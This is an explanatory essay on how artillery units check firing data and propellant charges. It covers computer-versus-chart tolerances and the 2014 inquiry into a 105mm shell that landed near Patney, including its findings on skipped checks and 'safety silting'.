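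All this applies to training. For deployed units in combat, the 2025 regulation is only advisory. The SOP makes no exception for combat, but it is only a guideline. None of these documents orders a unit in combat to compute every mission twice independently, so that depends mostly on the commander and the unit's own procedure. Army instructors quoted in the U.S. Army's *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* justify manual skills as a backup if the digital system fails. A commander who also wants soldiers to check the computer against the chart while it is working has to order it in writing.

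### Why two correct solutions can differ

In its 1970 manual for the FADAC computer, as later amended, the US Army said that firing data worked out by hand with a chart "will not necessarily agree" with the computer's, because the hand method relies on assumed or approximate data and accepts some inaccuracy for the sake of speed. The size of the difference depends on those approximations and on the accuracy of the computer's inputs.

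One approximation comes from reading the chart. A soldier reads the range with a ruler and a pin, and two careful soldiers will read it slightly differently. Another comes from correcting the elevation when the target is higher or lower than the gun. The 1996 SOP has the second chart operator keep a map color-coded with average values for this correction, and the average for an area will be a little off for most of the targets inside it.

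Computers also take shortcuts. FADAC had a button for small corrections during a mission, which adjusted the previous answer by trigonometry instead of simulating a new trajectory. If the observer moved the aim by more than 400 meters in range or to the side, or 50 meters in height, the machine ran the full simulation automatically. But it tested each correction separately, so several small ones could add up to more than 400 meters without triggering a new simulation, and the operator had to notice when this happened. A check solution made late in such a mission might have differed from the computer's because the computer's was rougher.

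Differences like these occur even when nobody has made a mistake. Other differences look the same but come from mismatched inputs. For example, if the chart uses corrections from this morning's weather and the computer uses a message from an hour ago, the two solutions may be a few mils apart. Before deciding how much disagreement is normal, a unit should give both the same weather data or knowingly accept the difference.

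### Setting the tolerance

The 30 meters and 3 mils in the SOP are tolerances between two charts. They allow for the differences that arise when two people plot and measure the same thing in the same way. The 3-mil tolerance allows a larger miss at longer range, because 3 mils is about 18 meters to the side at 5,980 meters and about 60 meters at 20 kilometers.

Comparing a chart with a computer requires a separate tolerance, because the approximations in the manual method add to the plotting errors. The SOP doesn't give one, and the FADAC manual explains the differences but doesn't quantify them. A unit can work out a tolerance by running practice missions with both methods, making sure that each solution is free of mistakes, and recording the differences.

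Suppose these differences average zero and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.5 mils in deflection (an invented figure). If they follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of them will be within 1.5 mils of zero. An error in one solution shifts the difference by the size of the error, in addition to the ordinary scatter. The next table shows the effect of three possible tolerances.

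| Tolerance | Correct missions stopped | 4-mil errors caught | 10-mil errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 mils | about 5% | about 75% | nearly all |
| ±4.5 mils | about 0.3% | about 37% | nearly all |
| ±6 mils | less than 0.01% | about 9% | more than 99% |

With the tightest tolerance, ±3 mils, the center stops roughly one correct mission in 22. With ±4.5 mils it stops fewer than three in 1,000, but it misses almost two-thirds of the 4-mil errors. If one mission in 1,000 has a 4-mil error, a unit using ±3 mils will investigate about 60 false alarms for every such error it finds, and a unit using ±4.5 mils will investigate about seven. People who have investigated dozens of false alarms in a row may stop looking carefully, and the detection rate would then be lower than the 75% in the table.

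The choice of tolerance depends on the effect of a 4-mil error, which at 10 kilometers moves the shell about 40 meters to the side. That is serious if friendly troops are close to the target, but much less so if the nearest people are 2 kilometers away, and the wider tolerance still catches the 10-mil errors. A unit could reasonably use a tight tolerance for targets near friendly troops and a wider one for everything else, provided that it fixes both in advance, because an officer who picks the tolerance after seeing the difference will tend to pick one that lets the mission go ahead.

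Reducing the scatter is better than either. If more careful plotting cut the standard deviation from 1.5 mils to 1 mil, a tolerance of ±3 mils would stop only 0.3% of correct missions and catch about 84% of 4-mil errors. This improves on the first two rows of the table.

The example leaves out several complications. The differences may not average zero. If the chart gives 2 mils more than the computer on average, a tolerance of ±3 mils will stop about a quarter of correct missions, and the unit should look for the reason before it widens the limit. Comparing several settings also adds false alarms. If deflection and elevation each stop 5% of correct missions independently, together they stop nearly 10%. At a known range, one mil of deflection corresponds to a fixed distance on the ground, but the effect of one mil of elevation also depends on the charge and on how steeply the gun is firing.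 A tolerance for elevation should therefore start from how many meters of error the unit will accept.

The safety limits have no tolerance. In the SOP's example, an elevation 3 mils below the minimum makes the data unsafe, although a 3-mil difference in deflection between two charts would be acceptable. It would be prudent to check both solutions against the limits. If the primary solution is 1 mil inside the limit and the check solution is 1 mil outside, they agree well within tolerance, but the center has good reason to stop.

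### When the two solutions disagree

If the difference is larger than the tolerance, the center withholds the command, and it can do so before anyone knows which solution is wrong. A manual center does not send the quadrant elevation. A digital center does not release the message or, if the crew already has the data, tells them not to fire.

The two operators compare their inputs next, because this is quick and one wrong digit can produce a very large error. The section chief reads the target location from the written request, and the operators each confirm what they entered or plotted. They then confirm that both solutions are for the same gun, shell, charge and type of path. After that, they compare the gun's position, the weather message and the stored corrections.

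The pattern of a disagreement often suggests its cause. A difference in a single mission suggests an error in the target's coordinates. A difference of about the same size in every mission suggests a wrong stored value, and if only one gun shows it, the error is probably in that gun's own corrections. If the deflections match but the elevations are far apart, the likely causes are a different charge, a different path or a wrong height for the target. These patterns are only hints, so a center should confirm the cause before firing.

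If the inputs match but the solutions still differ, both operators should start again from the original message. If their new solutions also differ, the officer can ask another center for a third. A third solution that matches one of the first two suggests the other is wrong, but this isn't conclusive if the matching solutions come from the same software. In an emergency, the officer may have to decide before anyone has found the cause. Handing the mission to another battery whose two solutions agree is usually better than guessing.

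Averaging the two solutions is always wrong as a way to settle a disagreement. Suppose that one deflection is 3,240 mils and the other is 3,290 (invented figures). The average, 3,265, is 25 mils from each, so if either solution was right, firing the average would miss by about 250 meters at 10 kilometers. Averaging helps when two measurements differ only by small random errors, but such differences fall within the tolerance, and the center can fire the primary solution. A difference outside the tolerance probably means that somebody made a mistake, and the average would keep half of that error. Under the SOP, the section chief verifies the charts and then chooses one of the two chart ranges, which is better than averaging. For a check on a computer, the chief should wait to choose until he or she can explain why the other figure was wrong.

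A large difference between the computer's answer and the manual check may be the computer's error. The FADAC manual said the computer is the more accurate of the two when its inputs are correct, but this explains differences of a few mils, not a difference of 50. The program can also be wrong. The 1999 pages of FM 6-40 include a warning about SADARM, an artillery shell that releases two devices to search for armored vehicles. Version 10 of the Battery Computer System, the Army's battery-level gun computer at the time, had the wrong height for the shell to open. The U.S. Marine Corps' edition of the manual instructs soldiers to correct the height by 100 to 300 meters, depending on the charge and elevation.

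The printed tables for SADARM came in an older and a newer edition, and the older one needed the same correction as the computer. A soldier who checked the computer against the older tables, without the correction, would probably have found that they agreed. The newer tables would have given a different, correct answer, which a center that always sided with its computer would have rejected.

### How the check goes wrong

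A check can follow every prescribed step and still catch few errors, probably most often because the checker sees the primary answer first. Someone who has just read "deflection 3,286" on a screen can easily read 3,286 from a chart, or redo a measurement that came out as 3,268 until it is closer. The 1996 sequence gives partial protection, because the second operator measures before the first one announces a figure. But the second operator then only has to say "check," so nobody can tell whether they measured a figure at all. A simple remedy is for the checker to write down the complete check solution before seeing or hearing the primary one, and then read out the numbers instead of saying "check." A third person can then compare the two solutions.

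The checker should also take the target's coordinates from the written request or the radio, even if copying them from the first operator's screen would be faster.

Uneven rechecking is harder to notice. When the two solutions disagree, many people rework only the check, because they trust the chart less than the computer, and they stop if the new answer matches. This corrects mistakes in the check but not in the computer's data, and a tired operator who knows the expected answer will sooner or later produce it. Both sides should therefore start again, and the record should show the first pair of answers as well as the last.

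A center may carefully check the first set of data but not the observer's corrections, although each correction produces new settings and a new chance to type a wrong number. The computer may also send the data to the gun while the checker is still working. If the crew can fire before the comparison is finished, the checker can only report a mistake afterward, or order check firing and hope the crew hears it in time.

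The safety limits can go out of date. In a procedure called registration, units sometimes fire at a known point, measure how far their shells land from where the data predict, and correct their settings by the difference. This also changes the settings that correspond to the edge of the permitted area. Under the U.S. Army's mortar manual, the safety officer therefore modifies the safety diagram after a registration or a weather update. If the center keeps using the old card, a check that finds the data "safe" may be using limits that no longer match the permitted area on the ground.

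## Checking the gun and the charge

When two solutions agree and fall inside up-to-date safety limits, the fire direction center releases the firing data. The crew then sets the gun to those numbers and loads it. A mistake at this stage can send a shell far outside the permitted area even when the center's data are correct. Each elevation is correct for only one charge, so a crew that loads more propellant than the center assumed will overshoot the target.

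### What the crew can check

The US Army's *FM 6-50* (1996), a manual for gun batteries, makes the section chief, who commands a single gun, responsible for checking. The chief verifies the firing data, makes sure the gunner has the correct view through the sight, and checks that the bubbles in the spirit levels are centered, because otherwise the settings are inaccurate. The checklist in *Appendix O* adds the combination of shell and fuze, the fuze setting and the charge. The manual is old, and units could change the list for local needs, but any gun crew has to check roughly these things.

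Reading the settings back can mean repeating what was heard over the radio or reading the numbers off the gun's own scale. A crew needs to do both, because the first checks only that the settings were received correctly. Suppose the center sends a deflection of 3,180 mils and the gunner hears it correctly but sets 3,108 (invented figures). If he repeats what he heard, he will say 3,180 and the center won't notice the error. If the section chief reads the scale, he will find 3,108.

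On the British 105-millimeter light gun, the propellant comes in a cartridge with five colored bags, and the crew removes bags to make a smaller charge. Charge 1 is the red bag alone, charge 4 is the red, white, blue and orange bags, and charge 5 adds the green bag. A plug called a becket holds the bags in place. No scale shows the charge, and while the becket is in, nobody can see which bags are behind it.

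Someone can check the charge by taking out the plug and looking into the cartridge, or by counting the bags that the crew removed. A soldier who looks inside may see what he expects to see, but his mistake doesn't affect the number of bags in the surplus pile. The count is therefore separate evidence about the same cartridges, much as a second survey is separate evidence of the gun's position.

### The shell that landed near Patney

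On the morning of March 5, 2014, a farmer near Patney, a village about 4 kilometers north of the Salisbury Plain Training Area in southern England, heard a loud whistle and then an explosion. He searched the nearby fields but found nothing. Two days later he came across a crater about 600 meters from his house.

The fullest account of what happened is in the Army Personnel Service Group's *Direction to Convene a Service Inquiry (SI) into 105mm HE Artillery Round* (2016). The file includes both the order for an inquiry and the findings of its panel, which heard witnesses in 2017. Two artillery regiments had been firing on the plain that week. One had 155-millimeter guns, which could reach only 9.9 kilometers with the charges they were using, and the crater was more than 13 kilometers from any of them. BAE Systems identified the fragments as parts of a 105-millimeter high-explosive shell. The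 direction of the crater pointed to F Battery of 7th Parachute Regiment, Royal Horse Artillery.

The battery was supposed to be firing at charge 1, at a range of about 6 kilometers, but the shell flew almost 12. An ammunition specialist concluded that somebody had removed only the green bag from one cartridge, leaving a charge 4, and the panel agreed that a charge 4 was the cause. BBC News' *Wiltshire stray shell* put the miss at five miles, more than the inquiry's distances imply, and reported that the Army was already blaming human error and a wrong charge.

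A similar scare had occurred on the plain in April 1988, when a shell from a 105-millimeter light gun landed in a back garden in the village of Enford, according to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament (*HC Deb 20 April 1988 vol 131 cc499-500W*). A piece of metal hit a boy at school but did not injure him.

### The checks that should have caught it

F Battery had moved into position just before midnight and got up at 6 a.m. From about 6:45 each gun received some 50 rounds, and the crews prepared the cartridges behind the guns. For charge 1, a crew member called the coverer had to check that only the red bag was left in each cartridge. The panel thought that one cartridge must have passed this check with too much propellant, since the crews had moved the surplus bags away from the guns and nobody could have added propellant afterward.

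A safety officer should have checked the cartridges next, before the crew moved them up to the gun. British rules required one gun position safety officer with no other duties, supported by a gun line safety officer when the guns were spread out. F Battery had two guns in one place and three about 200 meters to the west. The evidence suggests that the senior safety officer covered the first group and his assistant covered the second, which included the two guns under suspicion, Guns 5 and 6. The rules for that assistant contradicted each other. Under the range's standing orders, he had to check the charges independently, but under the artillery's safety pamphlet, he was not responsible for checking that the crew loaded the correct charge. The pamphlet also limited him to two guns on a dispersed position, and he had three.

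The last check takes place at loading. The loader removes the plug and shows the open cartridge to the detachment commander, who commands the gun and says whether the charge is correct. It is the only check made after all the handling is over, and the person making it is responsible for what goes into the gun. The panel concluded that the crew cannot have done this check properly on March 5, because four bags look very different from one.

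The crew could still have noticed the wrong charge after the shot, because a light gun is much louder and recoils much harder at charge 4 than at charge 1. Anyone who noticed should have called "safety check firing" to stop all the guns, but nobody did, and the exercise went on for two more days. The panel accepted that most of the soldiers on the position might have missed the noise if several guns fired together, but it didn't accept that the gun's own crew had missed it.

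The observers did not report a missing shell either. The ammunition specialist thought they should have noticed, but the panel disagreed, with good reason. Several shells may land at once, and some land in folds in the ground. If observers stopped the guns each time they failed to see a burst, many missions would never finish.

The surplus bags were the last piece of evidence, and the battery burned them. No record shows that anyone counted them first, although the rules required it. A count might have revealed the error. By a rough calculation, cutting fifty cartridges down to charge 1 leaves 200 surplus bags. If one cartridge kept its white, blue and orange bags, there would be only 197, with 50 green bags and 49 of each other color, which points to a single charge 4 cartridge. A count before firing could have prevented the accident, but in March 2014 the rules required a count only before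 burning, so a crew that followed them would have discovered the error the same day, too late to prevent the accident. The panel's report is inconsistent about who was responsible for the count. It names the section commander on the gun line in one place and a choice of officers in another, beginning with the battery captain, a post that was vacant.

The vacancy was part of a wider staff shortage. The regiment had shrunk from 442 people to 357 and still had to provide two batteries of six guns. The master gunner of the Royal School of Artillery told the panel that regiments often deploy as many guns as they can with the smallest possible crews, and give people two or three jobs at once. The commanding officer had considered the staffing and judged the risk acceptable. The panel treated the shortage as a possible contributing factor but gave more weight to the habit of cutting corners to save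 time.

### What the inquiry could not establish

The panel could not prove which gun fired the shell. Each gun had a display that stored its settings and the speed of each shell, as measured by a small radar. Gun 5's display showed a reading of zero on March 5, followed by two unusually slow rounds. That was suspicious, but witnesses said a zero can have causes other than too much propellant, and the display also held zeros from earlier firing. Gun 6's radar recorded no speeds at all during the exercise. An earlier report had attributed this to a technical fault, and the panel accepted that explanation but could not confirm it. One of the earlier investigators said he was "100% confident" it was Gun 5. The panel settled on Gun 5 on the balance of probability, which seems about right, given that Gun 6 had no readings to compare.

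The panel also could not settle who was in charge of safety that morning. A document issued before the exercise named one lieutenant, the Army's accident investigators listed three, and no signed form survived. One officer said he had probably signed the form, and described the division of work as "Mate, I'll take these guns, you take them." Under the artillery's pamphlet, the safety officer should not change during a practice unless the officer in charge ordered it and told range control. The panel found no evidence that anyone had told range control about a change.

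The panel interviewed 14 people who had been on the position, and all of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. The panel still concluded that some members of the battery must have known about the shell and decided not to report it. It inferred this from how different the two charges are, and nobody admitted it. Military police referred two members of the battery to the Service Prosecuting Authority, which decided in 2016 not to prosecute them. The inquiry had to wait for that decision, so witnesses were trying to recall an ordinary morning almost three years earlier.

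Investigators could have settled some of this from paper records, but the rules required the battery to keep them for only 48 hours, and about 52 hours passed before anyone knew there was something to investigate. The surviving radio logs were too poor to match to the guns' displays. The regiment's report came out more than seven months after the event, because the commanding officer did not want to interfere with the police, and he based it mainly on other people's investigations. The panel recommended that units write such reports within five to ten days, alongside any police inquiry, and keep the battery's record of what each gun had fired until seven days after an exercise. Whoever designs a check should have the evidence kept for longer than an error could stay hidden.

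### Three rounds on film

To prepare for the hearings, two members of the panel visited the Royal School of Artillery to see the drills. On December 1, 2016, they watched a crew from a different regiment fire a hasty mission of three rounds. The crew knew that the visitors were filming and why they were there. For each round, the loader held out the cartridge and the crew spoke the words of the charge check, but nobody removed the plug, so the detachment commander was looking at a closed cartridge each time.

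Only the panel's president noticed the mistake, and the film showed he was right. Neither of the two experienced gunnery instructors on the position had seen it, though one was there mainly to keep the visitors safe. An instructor then took the crew off the exercise and withdrew its qualification, and the soldiers went through remedial training.

The panel called the loader and the detachment commander as witnesses and asked why a crew might leave the plug in. The commander said that the coverer had already shown him the cartridge for checking just outside the trails, the legs of the gun. It had moved less than a meter since, he said, so the charge could not have changed, and officers and others had looked at it even earlier. "I think more people are checking nowadays than actually need to be," he said. The loader also saw no need to look twice within five seconds, and added that some commanders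 tell their crews just to load.

Their reasoning is sound for a cartridge that has been through the earlier checks. But a crew that has handled dozens of cartridges in a day can easily believe it has seen all of them when it hasn't, and the final look is meant to catch any it missed.

Speed was the other reason. Almost all the gunners the panel interviewed said they wanted to be first to finish a mission, and most said that safety checks slowed them down. One said that crews sometimes skip checking cartridges "just to aid speed." The panel described a culture in which "first is best." Crews compete publicly over how quickly they fire but get no visible reward for checking a charge properly.

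The panel argued that it was most unlikely to have filmed the only lapse since 2014, and concluded that crews routinely miss this check. The film makes it hard to believe that the lapse was very rare, but it doesn't show whether crews skipped the check in 2% of missions or 50%. Assuming the visitors watched ten missions, their chance of seeing at least one lapse would be about 1% if crews skipped the check in one mission in 1,000, about 10% at one in 100, and about 65% at one in ten. The three rounds don't count as three separate lapses, because the same crew fired them in the same rush. The loader's remark that some commanders leave out the check is better evidence that the habit was common.

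### Double signatures and "safety silting"

By the time of the film, the Army had been adding checks for more than two years. Firing on the plain resumed with extra controls on March 14, 2014, nine days after the accident. A week later, *Range Advice Note 1/14* (2014), issued by the Defence Infrastructure Organisation, which manages British military ranges, extended these controls to all live artillery firing. Units had to move charge preparation from the gun to a central area. They also had to account for surplus bags on a form, get two signatures before firing, and keep the form for at least 30 days. A gunnery instructor had to be present in every gun area.

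These controls dealt only with charges. On March 20, three 155-millimeter smoke shells released their contents early over the plain and fell short of the permitted target area, but inside the danger area, according to the Defence Infrastructure Organisation's *Range Advice Note 3/14* (2014). That notice changed the rules to deal with faulty fuzes, which counting propellant bags would not reveal.

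The measures in the first note were to last until the investigation ended. Later in 2014, the Army added central preparation and other new controls to the artillery's permanent safety pamphlet. It also raised the minimum crew for a light gun from four to five and reworded the final check so that the loader had to name the charge. The panel approved of several of these steps but thought the Army should have kept new controls temporary until it knew what had gone wrong.

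There is a good case for the double signature. It requires the count before firing, when it can still prevent an accident, and makes two named people responsible for it. Central preparation keeps the surplus bags from all the guns in one place and leaves no spare propellant at the gun. The panel thought that the shell would not have left the range if the later rules had existed in March 2014 and people had followed them. It recommended keeping the form unchanged. The filmed crew also provides some evidence for the early checks, because it skipped the last check on three rounds and the inquiry records no wrong charge among them.

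Witnesses, however, also described "safety silting", in which layers of checking build up over time. By 2017 as many as five people could look at a charge between its preparation and its arrival at the gun. The panel thought that a detachment commander who knows that more senior people have checked and signed for a cartridge will feel less responsible for it, so an extra layer may make the whole process less safe. Laboratory experiments on shared checking test this idea more directly than an inquiry can. Counting the leftover bags is also laborious, since preparing 300 rounds at charge 1 leaves about 1,200 of them. The special safety officers are present only in training. On operations the crew makes up its own charges, so a crew that has learned to rely on other people's signatures would have only its own check left, which would be the weakest one.

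The panel's evidence for complacency is limited to a few witnesses and one filmed crew, with no comparison of crews before and after the new rules. The final check also seems to have failed on March 5, 2014, before the Army added these layers, so they can't be the whole explanation. But several layers already existed then, and the panel says too much confidence in the earlier checks was part of what went wrong that morning.

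The value of another check depends largely on whether it misses the same cartridges as the existing ones. Suppose that an early check misses 1% of wrongly prepared cartridges and the detachment commander's careful final check independently misses 1% of those that reach him. One wrongly prepared cartridge in 10,000 then gets into the gun. Now suppose that a second early check is added, which also misses 1%, and the commander relaxes so much that he misses half of what reaches him. If the two early checks miss cartridges independently, the rate still improves to one in 20,000. If they miss the same ones, perhaps because a tarpaulin hid a cartridge from both checkers, the rate is one in 200, which is 50 times worse than before. These figures are invented, but they are a reason to keep the count, which uses separate evidence, and to be wary of adding a third or fourth person who looks at the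 same row of cartridges.

The panel asked the Army to review how many times people check a charge and whether an instructor needs to attend the start of every live practice. One instructor can't watch a whole battery, and on December 1 two instructors missed the same fault three times in a row.

The panel also proposed taking the main safety officers from outside the unit that is firing. An outsider has less reason to care whether the battery outperforms others, and may be better rested. Under the existing system, an officer could work a tactical job overnight with little sleep, then take over safety at 8 a.m., an hour before live firing began. Using outsiders would also let the battery's own young officers practice the jobs they would do in combat. But it would take people away from other units, and the panel conceded that this might be unrealistic for the assistant safety officers, whom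 a battery needs only some of the time.

A signed handover of safety duty would take almost no effort. The new officer signs a dated form, the previous officer is released from the duty, and everyone on the position knows whom to ask. This wouldn't make anyone check cartridges more carefully, but it would end informal arrangements such as "I'll take these guns", in which each officer may assume that the other is overseeing the whole position. The signature's meaning in law and doctrine is a separate question.

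The most interesting proposal was to give crews more practice in changing charges. On a fixed-charge position, every cartridge arrives at the gun with the same charge, and the crew may not alter it. The panel wanted more use of positions with only a maximum charge, where the crew removes further bags as the mission requires. The range still limits the charge, but the detachment commander has to judge whether each cartridge holds the right one for the mission. Crews will make more mistakes when they have more to do, and a wrong charge below the maximum can still put a shell in the wrong place. That risk seems worth taking on a range with plenty of empty ground, because crews will have to make the same changes in combat, where mistakes do more harm.

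### Telling a performed check from a recited one

A check can detect an error only if the error would change its result. On December 1, the loader and the commander would have said the same words even if one of the three cartridges had held an extra bag, so their check gave no information about the charge.

The Army's new wording for the drill is a weaker check than it seems. Having to say "check charge 1" makes the loader think about the number, but if every round that day is charge 1, he knows what to say before he picks up the cartridge. An answer is better evidence of a check when the speaker can get it only by looking. For instance, the commander might name the colors he sees if the charge changes from one mission to the next. If the charge is fixed, after a morning's firing he can recite even the colors without looking.

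Supervisors should therefore watch what the crew does rather than listen for the right phrases. In a real charge check, the commander looks at the open cartridge. A supervisor who tries to follow the whole gun position will probably hear the right phrases and move on. It works better to stand by one gun for a few missions and watch for that one action, or to film the loading and review it with the crew afterward. If a crew takes no longer to load with the check than without it, the check probably isn't happening.

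The most direct test is to plant an error. In a dry drill, with dummy cartridges and no live ammunition nearby, an instructor can put an extra bag in one cartridge and see whether the commander says "wrong." One missed cartridge is stronger evidence than a year of forms on which everything was correct, but it takes many trials to show that a crew rarely misses errors. A crew that catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. The crew will also be more alert if it knows that a test is coming.

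A soldier can also fill in a form without checking anything. If the card already shows that 50 cartridges should leave 200 bags, a tired soldier can write 200 without counting. He should count the bags by color and write down the totals before he sees the expected figure, and somebody else should compare the two. Occasionally an honest count will be wrong because a bag has blown away or someone has lost track, and the unit must hold fire and recount. A supervisor should worry more about a unit that has never had to recount, and should watch its next count.

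## What the check costs in time, staff and training

Any soldier can count leftover propellant bags, but calculating a second set of firing data takes a trained person, who may use the skill only a few times a year. The calculation also takes most of a minute, during which troops may be waiting for the shells.

### How long a second solution takes

*Last line of defense* (Gaylord, 2011) describes a US Army chart operator, Private First Class Bronson Koeber, at an exercise in Washington State. He plotted a target's coordinates on gridded paper, and in less than a minute he could tell his section where the howitzer should fire. His section chief said that AFATDS could answer within seconds, but he didn't count the time taken to type in the observer's information, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than those times suggest.

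The U.S. Marine Corps' *Artillery Training and Readiness Manual* (2018) sets time limits for fire direction centers. The table gives some of them in minutes and seconds.

| Task | AFATDS | Backup computer | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of an ordinary mission | 1:00 | 2:00 | 1:30 |
| Later rounds of the same mission | 0:30 | 1:15 | 0:30 |
| Immediate suppression (urgent fire to make an enemy take cover) | 0:30 | 2:00 | 0:30 |
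| Planned target | 0:45 | 2:00 | 0:30 |
| First round of a second, simultaneous mission | 1:15 | 2:15 | 1:45 |

By these standards, working by hand takes 30 seconds longer than AFATDS for the first round and no longer for later rounds. For a planned target, working by hand is quicker. BUCS, an old backup computer, is the slowest method in every row, although for one kind of smoke mission the standards allow Marines two minutes with either computer and three by hand. A newer handheld device may well be faster, but a unit that chooses a second computer to save time should test its speed first.

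These are passing marks for training. They don't show how long crews take on an ordinary day, when the team working by hand may be tired or out of practice.

### When the check delays the gun

The delay depends more on what the gun crew does during the check than on how long the check takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer takes 5 seconds, the manual solution 50 and the comparison 5, and that the crew needs 40 seconds to lay the gun (set its direction and elevation). Without a check, the gun is ready after 45 seconds.

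Suppose the checker starts at the same moment as the computer operator, and the center releases the data only when the two solutions agree. The comparison ends at 55 seconds, the crew starts work, and the gun is ready at 95, so the check adds 50 seconds. If the center instead sends the data at once and tells the crew to wait for permission to fire, the crew lays the gun while the checker is still working. The crew finishes at 45 seconds and permission arrives at 55, so the check adds 10 seconds.

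The table also shows the results under the Marine Corps limits for a first round (60 seconds by computer and 90 by hand), assuming the comparison and the laying take as long as before.

| Arrangement | Gun ready, invented times | Gun ready, Marine Corps limits |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Data sent at once, permission withheld | 55 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Data held until the solutions agree | 95 seconds | 135 seconds |
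| Checker starts after the computer finishes, data held | 100 seconds | 195 seconds |

Under the Marine Corps limits, withholding permission causes no delay, because the comparison ends five seconds before the crew has laid the gun. With the invented times, there would also be no delay if the manual solution took 40 seconds instead of 50.

Sending the data early is risky because the crew points the gun using unchecked numbers, and only an order keeps it from firing. Withholding the quadrant elevation, as in the 1996 procedure, is safer because a crew that mishears the order still lacks a number it needs. If setting the elevation takes 10 of the crew's 40 seconds, the gun in the example is ready at 65 seconds. The extra 10 seconds seem worthwhile on a training range, but the choice is less clear in combat.

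Small corrections are harder to check without delay because the crew barely has to move the gun, which leaves the checker little time to work during laying. If laying takes 10 seconds, the gun is ready after 15 seconds without a check and after 55 with one. Checking three such corrections adds two minutes to the mission.

False alarms also take time. With the tightest tolerance in the earlier example, ±3 mils, the center stops about one correct mission in 22. If it needs two minutes to resolve each false alarm, the average delay is only five or six seconds per mission, but the troops who requested a stopped mission wait the full two minutes.

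### People, charts and tools

The *Battery or Platoon Fire Direction Center SOP* lists six jobs in a center that works by hand. The center must be able to run around the clock, so everyone has to learn everyone else's job.

Cross-training lets people stand in for one another, but it doesn't put more people on duty. If six people split the day into two 12-hour shifts, three are on duty at any time. One supervises and one runs the computer, which leaves the third to handle the radio, the map and the chart. That person can work out a check solution when things are quiet, but when two requests arrive together, either the radio or the check will have to wait. Keeping a dedicated checker on duty at all hours takes two more people per center on 12-hour shifts, or three on 8-hour shifts.

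One checker also has limited capacity. At 55 seconds per solution, including the comparison, he could check about 65 sets of firing data in an hour without pausing, but nobody can keep that up for a whole shift. A computer can easily produce data faster than this, and a large number of AI-recommended targets would lengthen the queue. A unit should therefore decide in advance what to do when the checker falls behind, because otherwise the center will probably start firing without waiting for his check.

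Marines have 10 minutes to draw a chart after the operations chief announces the position data, and they need a new one whenever the guns move. *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains Allow ...* (Blackman, 2020) cites the US Army's current manual on manual gunnery. Under that manual, a center sets up its manual backup while it is improving the position and must not let this slow down the computer. A battery may therefore fire its first missions from a new position without a chart. At that point soldiers have just entered a new location and direction for the guns, and a mistake in either would spoil every mission until somebody found it.

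A partial remedy in the 1996 SOP is to prepare the chart for the next position before leaving the old one. This works if the guns end up in the planned position. If they don't, quickly comparing the new position with the map and a separate GPS reading is better than nothing while someone redraws the chart.

Paper, pins and protractors are cheap, but a unit has to own them. The 1996 SOP lists two sets of fire direction tools and a plotting set for every center. By 2017, the equipment for computing missions by hand was missing from artillery units' official equipment lists, according to an earlier thesis by Major Lucas Leinberger that Blackman summarizes. A commander who wants a chart check may therefore have to obtain the equipment first.

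### Keeping a rarely used skill

The US Army's Field Artillery School began to cut back its teaching of manual methods around 2009. In a July 2019 U.S. Army article, Colonel Samuel Saine, the school's assistant commandant, said it did so because improvements to AFATDS had made the system usable in all situations and because it greatly sped up firing. Those reasons were sensible if manual methods were only a slower way to get the same numbers.

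People in units noticed the loss of skill quite early. Captain Rick Helton, who commanded Koeber's battery in 2011, told Gaylord that fire direction was "a real perishable skill." He blamed ten years of unconventional wars, in which artillery soldiers had often done other work. Koeber used the chart almost entirely in training.

The school changed its training because electronic warfare had shut down systems in Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, and cyberattacks had disabled automated systems at civilian companies. Saine said these events "woke some people up." By July 2019 the school's commandant had spent a year putting manual work, and work with partly failed systems, back into every course, from those for new soldiers to those for colonels about to take command. New fire direction soldiers now started on paper and moved to the computer only when their instructors were satisfied they understood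 the basics. The Army also raised its standards for manual gunnery.

The manual training was meant to provide a backup, but the instructors noticed another benefit that matters more for checking. Staff Sergeant Chad Payne said that soldiers who don't understand the chart won't understand what the automated system is doing for them, and Saine said that the manual training had made soldiers and leaders more proficient. Neither gave figures, but the benefit is plausible because someone who has worked out a few hundred elevations by hand will have a sense of which ones look wrong.

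Skills learned at the school fade unless units practice them. U.S. Marine Corps standards require fire direction Marines to practice drawing and reading a chart at least every three months, and the officers who supervise them to do so every two. The interval for operating the main computer is also three months, but Marines use the computer in their ordinary work and may not touch the chart between practices.

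According to Blackman, the US Army's certification for a fire direction center includes 18 missions without live ammunition. Crews complete 14 with everything working, two with the computer cut off from the network and two by hand. Of the eight missions in the live-fire test, they complete six with everything working, one with the computer cut off and one by hand. A crew can therefore qualify after computing three of 26 missions by hand. For platoons and larger units, the commander chooses the mix, and Blackman points out that a commander could choose to do none by hand.

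Blackman had spent two years coaching units at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where infantry brigades and their artillery train against a mock enemy. He saw many of them struggle when a digital system failed, and some hesitated to use manual techniques without a coach beside them. He attributed this to a lack of will as well as skill. His evidence is limited because he had served mostly with howitzers that had no digital equipment, admits a bias toward manual methods, and relies largely on his own observations. Still, he was in a good position to see the problem, and his account fits what Helton had described nine years earlier.

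Jamming need not force a center back to paper. According to a 2017 Field Artillery School paper that Blackman also reviews, AFATDS can still compute accurate data without a network or GPS, as long as the operator enters the right inputs. When the network fails, more of those inputs have to be received by voice and typed in. Jamming therefore makes typing errors more likely, which is a better reason to check the computer's data than to abandon the computer.

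Using the chart as a check would also solve much of the training problem. A center that worked out a chart solution for 10 missions in each monthly exercise would do 120 a year, compared with the three in the certification. Operators could compare each answer with the computer's and know within a minute whether it was right. They would also be ready if the computer failed. The Army has already committed some of the resources the check would need.

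### The argument over speed

People who want less checking have a strong case. The US Army's older manual for observers, FM 6-30, requires everyone from the observer to the gun crew to work urgently and keep trying to shorten the mission. Soldiers who ask for artillery may be under fire, and a target such as a column of vehicles may move on within a minute. In immediate suppression, a Marine observer has 30 seconds to send the request and the center has 30 seconds to produce the data. Holding the data for another 50 seconds would nearly double the total.

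Delay also puts the guns at risk. Both sides use radars that track shells in flight to locate the guns that fired them, so a battery may come under fire soon after it shoots. Radar can't locate a gun that hasn't fired, so a delay before the first round is less dangerous than a later one, which keeps the gun in place after the enemy may have found it. Drones can find a silent gun, though, so waiting before the first round still carries some risk.

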